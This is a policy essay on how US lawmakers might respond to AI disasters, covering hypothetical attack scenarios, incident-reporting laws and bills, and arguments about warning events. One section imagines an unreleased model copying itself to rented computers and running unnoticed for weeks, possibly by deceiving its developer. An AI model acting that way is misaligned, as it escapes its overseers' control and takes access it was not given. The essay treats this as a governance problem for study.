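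If the attackers ran an openly available model on their own computers, no company would have records of its use, and investigators would need to seize the machines. The speed of the attack would reveal little about the model's role, because ordinary software can also hit many sites at once. Investigators could learn more by repeating the attack on a copy of a utility's network, with and without the model.

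### A biological attack

Suppose a man with a biology degree releases a pathogen and kills 30 people. The police find long conversations he had about it with a chatbot. Prosecutors say he could not have done it alone, while the chatbot's maker says he could have found everything he needed in a library.

People would disagree about AI's contribution, which could stop an AI law at the first step. Gomez and colleagues studied ten cases, including an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. Their criteria call for immediate action when AI helps someone make a biological weapon, but only after establishing that AI was a cause. They discarded the ricin case because the accused already knew some toxicology and nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

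Congress can act before it knows who was responsible for an attack. In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and two senators, and five people died. Congress tightened controls on dangerous pathogens in June 2002, six years before the FBI named its suspect. But the weapon was clearly anthrax, and stricter laboratory rules made sense whoever had sent the letters. In the chatbot case, people would disagree about what the weapon was.

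Congress would therefore probably regulate laboratories, or the companies that sell made-to-order DNA, before it regulated AI developers. That might be the better response, since screening DNA orders can stop an attacker no matter which model he used. But screening would not stop an attacker if a model helped him with a method that requires no DNA order.

To determine the cause, investigators would need the complete conversations, including the requests the chatbot refused, and the man's earlier notes and purchases, to see what he already knew. Researchers could then ask people with similar training to attempt a harmless version of the work, some with the model and some without. They might find that the model cut a year's work to three months. Both sides would then accept the facts but disagree about whether saving someone nine months counts as causing an attack.

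### A model outside its developer's control

Suppose an unreleased model copies itself to rented computers and runs there for three weeks before its developer notices. It damages nothing. The developer admits what happened, so the cause is fairly clear.

The public might never hear of it, though. California's reporting rule for a loss of control applies only if someone is hurt, and New York has adopted the same definition (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). If the model got out through a setting an engineer had left open, rather than by deceiving its developer, the developer might not have to report it.

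If the news did get out, reform would be most likely to stall when someone tried to turn one company's mistake into a rule for every company. Competitors would say their own containment was stronger, as oil executives did after the Deepwater Horizon spill. Congressional leaders would feel little pressure to schedule a vote because nobody would have been hurt.

The useful evidence would therefore be about the other companies. Investigators could rerun the model many times from the same starting point to see how often it escaped, then test competitors' models under the same conditions. If several escaped, blaming one developer would no longer make sense. Competitors would have little reason to lend their unreleased models, so someone would need the power to compel them. Investigators would also need to know what permissions the original model had and who approved them.

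This scenario most resembles the July 2026 incident. Repetition would also help most here, because a third escape from a third company would be hard to dismiss as bad luck. Congress might then require companies to report escapes, if the parties could agree on what happens to state laws.

### Slow harm to many users

Suppose a popular chatbot gradually makes a small share of its users more isolated or delusional. No single conversation looks like an emergency, and most users are happy with the product.

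Something like this may already be happening. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, according to Gomez and colleagues. Anthropic found signs that its models could seriously undermine users' judgment in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations it studied, but the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Neither figure measures how much harm the chatbots caused. Many of ChatGPT's more than 700 million weekly users would have had a mental illness anyway.

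Psychological harm spread across separate conversations would probably not be treated as an "incident" at all. Gomez and colleagues point out that AI laws treat each event separately, and that the harm met their own criteria for severity only after they grouped the conversations together. Policymakers and the public also don't all learn of the harm on the same day.

Individual deaths can partly make up for this. Parents of teenagers who killed themselves have sued chatbot companies and testified in Congress. In October 2025, California required the operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for users who talk about suicide. Congress has been slower on similar problems. The Kids Online Safety Act, which dealt mainly with social media, passed the Senate 91 to 3 in July 2024, but that Congress ended without a House floor vote on it. State laws and court settlements therefore seem more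 likely than a federal statute.

A company could settle much of the causal question by randomly giving some users a version that agreed with them less, or that ended very long conversations, and comparing how they fared with how other users did. Companies routinely run such experiments to improve their products, but outsiders can't because they don't have the data.

Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing a method from banks, which expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set level. AI companies would agree on common definitions of harm, monitor the rates of those harms continuously and report unusual increases. For slow harms, this would work much better than waiting for a single terrible event. But if companies measured the normal rate after the harm had begun, they would treat the existing damage as acceptable.

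### Five likely steps and an unlikely law

A reform can be unlikely even when it has a good chance at every step. Suppose that after an AI disaster, five things have to happen:

1. People accept that AI was a cause.
2. Someone has a bill that deals with that cause.
3. Congressional leaders bring it to a vote.
4. Both chambers pass it and the president signs it.
5. An agency enforces it, and it is still in force years later.

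If each step has a 70 percent chance of success, and we assume for now that the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. The 70 percent figure is invented, so the result is not a forecast, and other assumptions would give quite different answers.

| Assumption | Chance of lasting reform |
|---|---|
| Five independent steps at 70% | 17% |
| The same, with one step raised to 95% | 23% |
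| The same, with two steps raised to 95% | 31% |
| Four steps at 70% and one at 20% | 5% |
| Half the time every step is at 90%, half the time at 50% | 31% |
| All five steps succeed or fail together | 70% |

Preparation helps more when the step being prepared is weaker. Raising one step's chance of success from 70 to 95 percent adds only six percentage points to the overall chance of success. If nobody had drafted a bill and that step had only a 20 percent chance, the same preparation would raise the overall chance from 5 to 23 percent. Advocates should therefore work on the weakest step, even if they are better at a different one.

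The steps are also unlikely to be independent, because a favorable political climate helps with several of them. In the fifth row of the table, each step still has a 70 percent chance on average, but the climate is good half the time and bad half the time. Getting through one step makes a good climate more likely, so the chance rises to 76 percent at the second step and 87 percent by the fifth. The chance of getting through all five is 31 percent, almost twice the estimate that treats the steps as independent.

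Something that helps at one step can also hurt at another. A disaster that convinces one party that AI is dangerous might convince the other that its opponents are exploiting the deaths. A stricter bill may do more good if it passes but be less likely to pass. In such cases the true figure could be below 17 percent, so anyone who multiplies guesses in this way should say whether success at one step makes the next easier or harder.

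### The argument over warning events

Many people who worry about AI expect a warning event to persuade governments to act. Whether it would is disputed, partly because people disagree about what followed past catastrophes and partly because they disagree about whether those cases apply to AI.

Countries' responses to earlier crises suggest that five conditions make an international agreement more likely: an existing institution with the right expertise, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments whose interests align, and a solution ready to use. The Chernobyl nuclear disaster of April 1986 met all five. Radiation spread across Europe, its source was unmistakable, and the Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Within five months, governments adopted two binding conventions, one on early warning and one on emergency assistance. No treaty followed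 the earlier accident at Three Mile Island, which had harmed no other country.

The five conditions are sensible, but only a handful of famous cases support them, and people chose the conditions knowing how each case had turned out. Some cases fit poorly. Governments adopted a binding pandemic agreement in 2025 while still arguing about where COVID-19 came from, though the agreement has no real means of enforcement and the United States stayed out. The 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident had a clear cause and the same expert institution, but produced only a voluntary action plan, perhaps partly because the main treaties already existed.

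AI would fall short on most of the conditions today. No international body has both technical expertise in AI and the standing to bring China and the United States together. The conditions are less useful for predicting whether Congress will pass a law, since it can act on harm that stays inside the country.

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that an event persuades only people who already understand what it would mean. They imagine an AI system killing thousands of patients in intensive care. Hospitals at first report power cuts and faulty software updates, and most people have lost interest by the time investigators find the cause. On this view, advocates have to explain the danger before the disaster, because afterwards they will be competing with simpler explanations.

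This seems right for harms that people can't see or easily interpret, but less convincing for visible ones. After the Exxon Valdez spill, people didn't need a theory of tanker safety to be angry about oil-covered birds. A prior framework can also make agreement harder. People on both sides of the gun debate have very firm frameworks, and each new shooting tends to confirm them. Explaining AI risk in advance will help most if both parties hear it from people they trust.

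*Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more pessimistic. It argues that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, could kill everyone and would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. Any disaster that humanity survives would therefore almost certainly come from a weaker AI, and people could draw the wrong conclusion from it. If a terrorist tricked a chatbot into helping make a bioweapon, companies might say that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics, or that a smarter chatbot would have noticed the trick.

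The claim about superintelligence can't be tested in advance, but the prediction about how companies would respond is plausible. Anthropic already argues that the abilities that make its models useful to attackers also make them essential for defense. The July 2026 incident is partial evidence against the argument. It involved fairly limited systems, yet witnesses told senators it showed a risk of losing control of stronger ones.

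If Anyone Builds It also acknowledges that a small disaster could lead to a much larger response than it seemed to call for. Officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq used the September 11 attacks to justify doing so, although Iraq had little to do with them. The website gives this as a reason for people who want to ban superintelligence to prepare now. The example also shows that preparation can be dangerous, because the officials who were readiest in 2001 led the United States into a poorly justified war.

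Its other example, pathogen research, is out of date. In August 2025 it was still accurate to say that COVID-19 had not led the world to ban the riskiest experiments, but the United States has since banned federal funding for many of them. The ban took more than six years and doesn't cover most privately funded work, so the example still supports the complaint that reform is slow and incomplete.

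A more hopeful reply is that the historical cases are the wrong comparison. Mine explosions and oil spills killed other people, so politicians could put off reform. An AI that escaped human control could kill politicians and their families too. If politicians understood this, they would take AI as seriously as a possible war. For example, governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had exploded one.

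Personal danger seems to help reform when legislators agree about where the danger comes from. Congress moved fast after September 11 and the anthrax letters, when its members felt threatened. Its members were also in danger during the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, but a Senate minority blocked an independent commission, and Congress took nearly two years to reform how it counts electoral votes.

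Nuclear weapons are also a discouraging example. After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to abolish them, could not agree on how, and built tens of thousands. Fear of the weapons also gave each government a reason to have more of them than its rival. With AI, there is the added problem that politicians first have to believe in the danger.

### What could be ready beforehand

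Several bills in Congress would require AI developers to report incidents. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes one introduced on June 25, before the July incident. The kill switch bill would also require incident reports, according to POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). On the same day, July 23, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says it combines incident reports, independent audits and uniform national standards, with the heaviest duties on the largest developers.

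In 2026, the main obstacle for AI bills was getting a House vote. None of the eleven bills in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) had reached the House floor by mid-September. That week, members of both parties pressed House leaders to act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Another draft bill would have made little difference then. Democrats will control the House schedule from January, so the main obstacles will become the Senate's 60-vote requirement and the president's signature. The most useful new draft might be a narrow reporting bill that leaves state laws alone.

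Requiring AI companies to report incidents would help with the first step, because they usually have the best evidence of what their systems did and little reason to share it. Existing laws and proposals differ in what they cover and whether companies have to comply.

| Law or proposal | What counts as an incident | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mostly serious harm that has already happened | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
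| California's AI safety law | Deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, and some dangerous deception by a model | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Senator Warner's July 2026 bill | Any event that materially raises the risk of harm | Voluntary |
| Ortega's proposal | Any event that weakens the developer's safety case | Within 24 hours |

The laws that bind companies mostly leave out near misses, which are the events most likely to reveal a problem in time. Warner's July bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, includes near misses but lets companies decide whether to report them. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to new models at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 a day. By September Warner was backing a broader bill that would make incident reports compulsory.

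Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research suggests a way to define near misses. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), he proposes that developers write down, before releasing a model, why it does not threaten national security. One claim might be that the model can't help a non-expert find and exploit security flaws. Anything that later weakened one of those claims would count as an incident, even if nobody was hurt. The method would adapt as models changed, but somebody would have to check the claims, because a developer could limit its duties by keeping them vague. Ortega limits the proposal to publicly released systems, though he notes that developers could write such documents for internal ones.

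Companies won't notice every incident themselves. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services running generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38 percent of incidents. A reporting system should therefore accept reports from users and outside researchers too. Regulators would have to review the reports, and could miss a serious case among thousands of trivial ones.

Compulsory disclosure has helped in other industries, as the factory emissions data and the mining companies' reports to investors showed. Disclosure can reveal or reduce a problem without a new law, though neither example shows that it leads to one.

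An independent investigator could examine a case before companies and politicians settled on their own accounts of what happened. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports such a proposal from November. The Biden administration had created a similar board for cyberattacks, but it could not compel companies to cooperate, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. A board created by statute would be harder to dismantle.

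AI investigators would have a harder job than plane crash investigators, who can find a broken part in a wreck. Nobody can yet reliably trace a model's decision to a particular fault in the model. Ortega would give a government agency access to the system so that it could run its own tests. The agency could also make every relevant developer fix the weaknesses it found, a power the NTSB lacks.

Aviation also shows that Congress may not act even when it has a good investigation by a respected agency and bills ready to pass. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Eighteen months later, the NTSB's chair was still urging Congress to end a standoff over competing safety bills (Shepardson, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*, 2026). That October the Army released its own investigation, which found "breakdowns across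 all layers of conflict management," and negotiations were still going on (Roll Call, *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks*, 2026).

The case for preparing reforms in advance is still fairly good, since earlier work made both the Oil Pollution Act and Texas's first winter rule quicker to write. But fields that prepare also tend to have organized experts and allies in government, so it is hard to say how much the drafts themselves contributed. Within two months of the collision near Washington, and after an urgent NTSB recommendation, the Federal Aviation Administration used its existing power to restrict helicopter flights around the airport. No federal agency has comparable power over AI developers, so acting on an investigator's findings about an AI disaster could require legislation from Congress.
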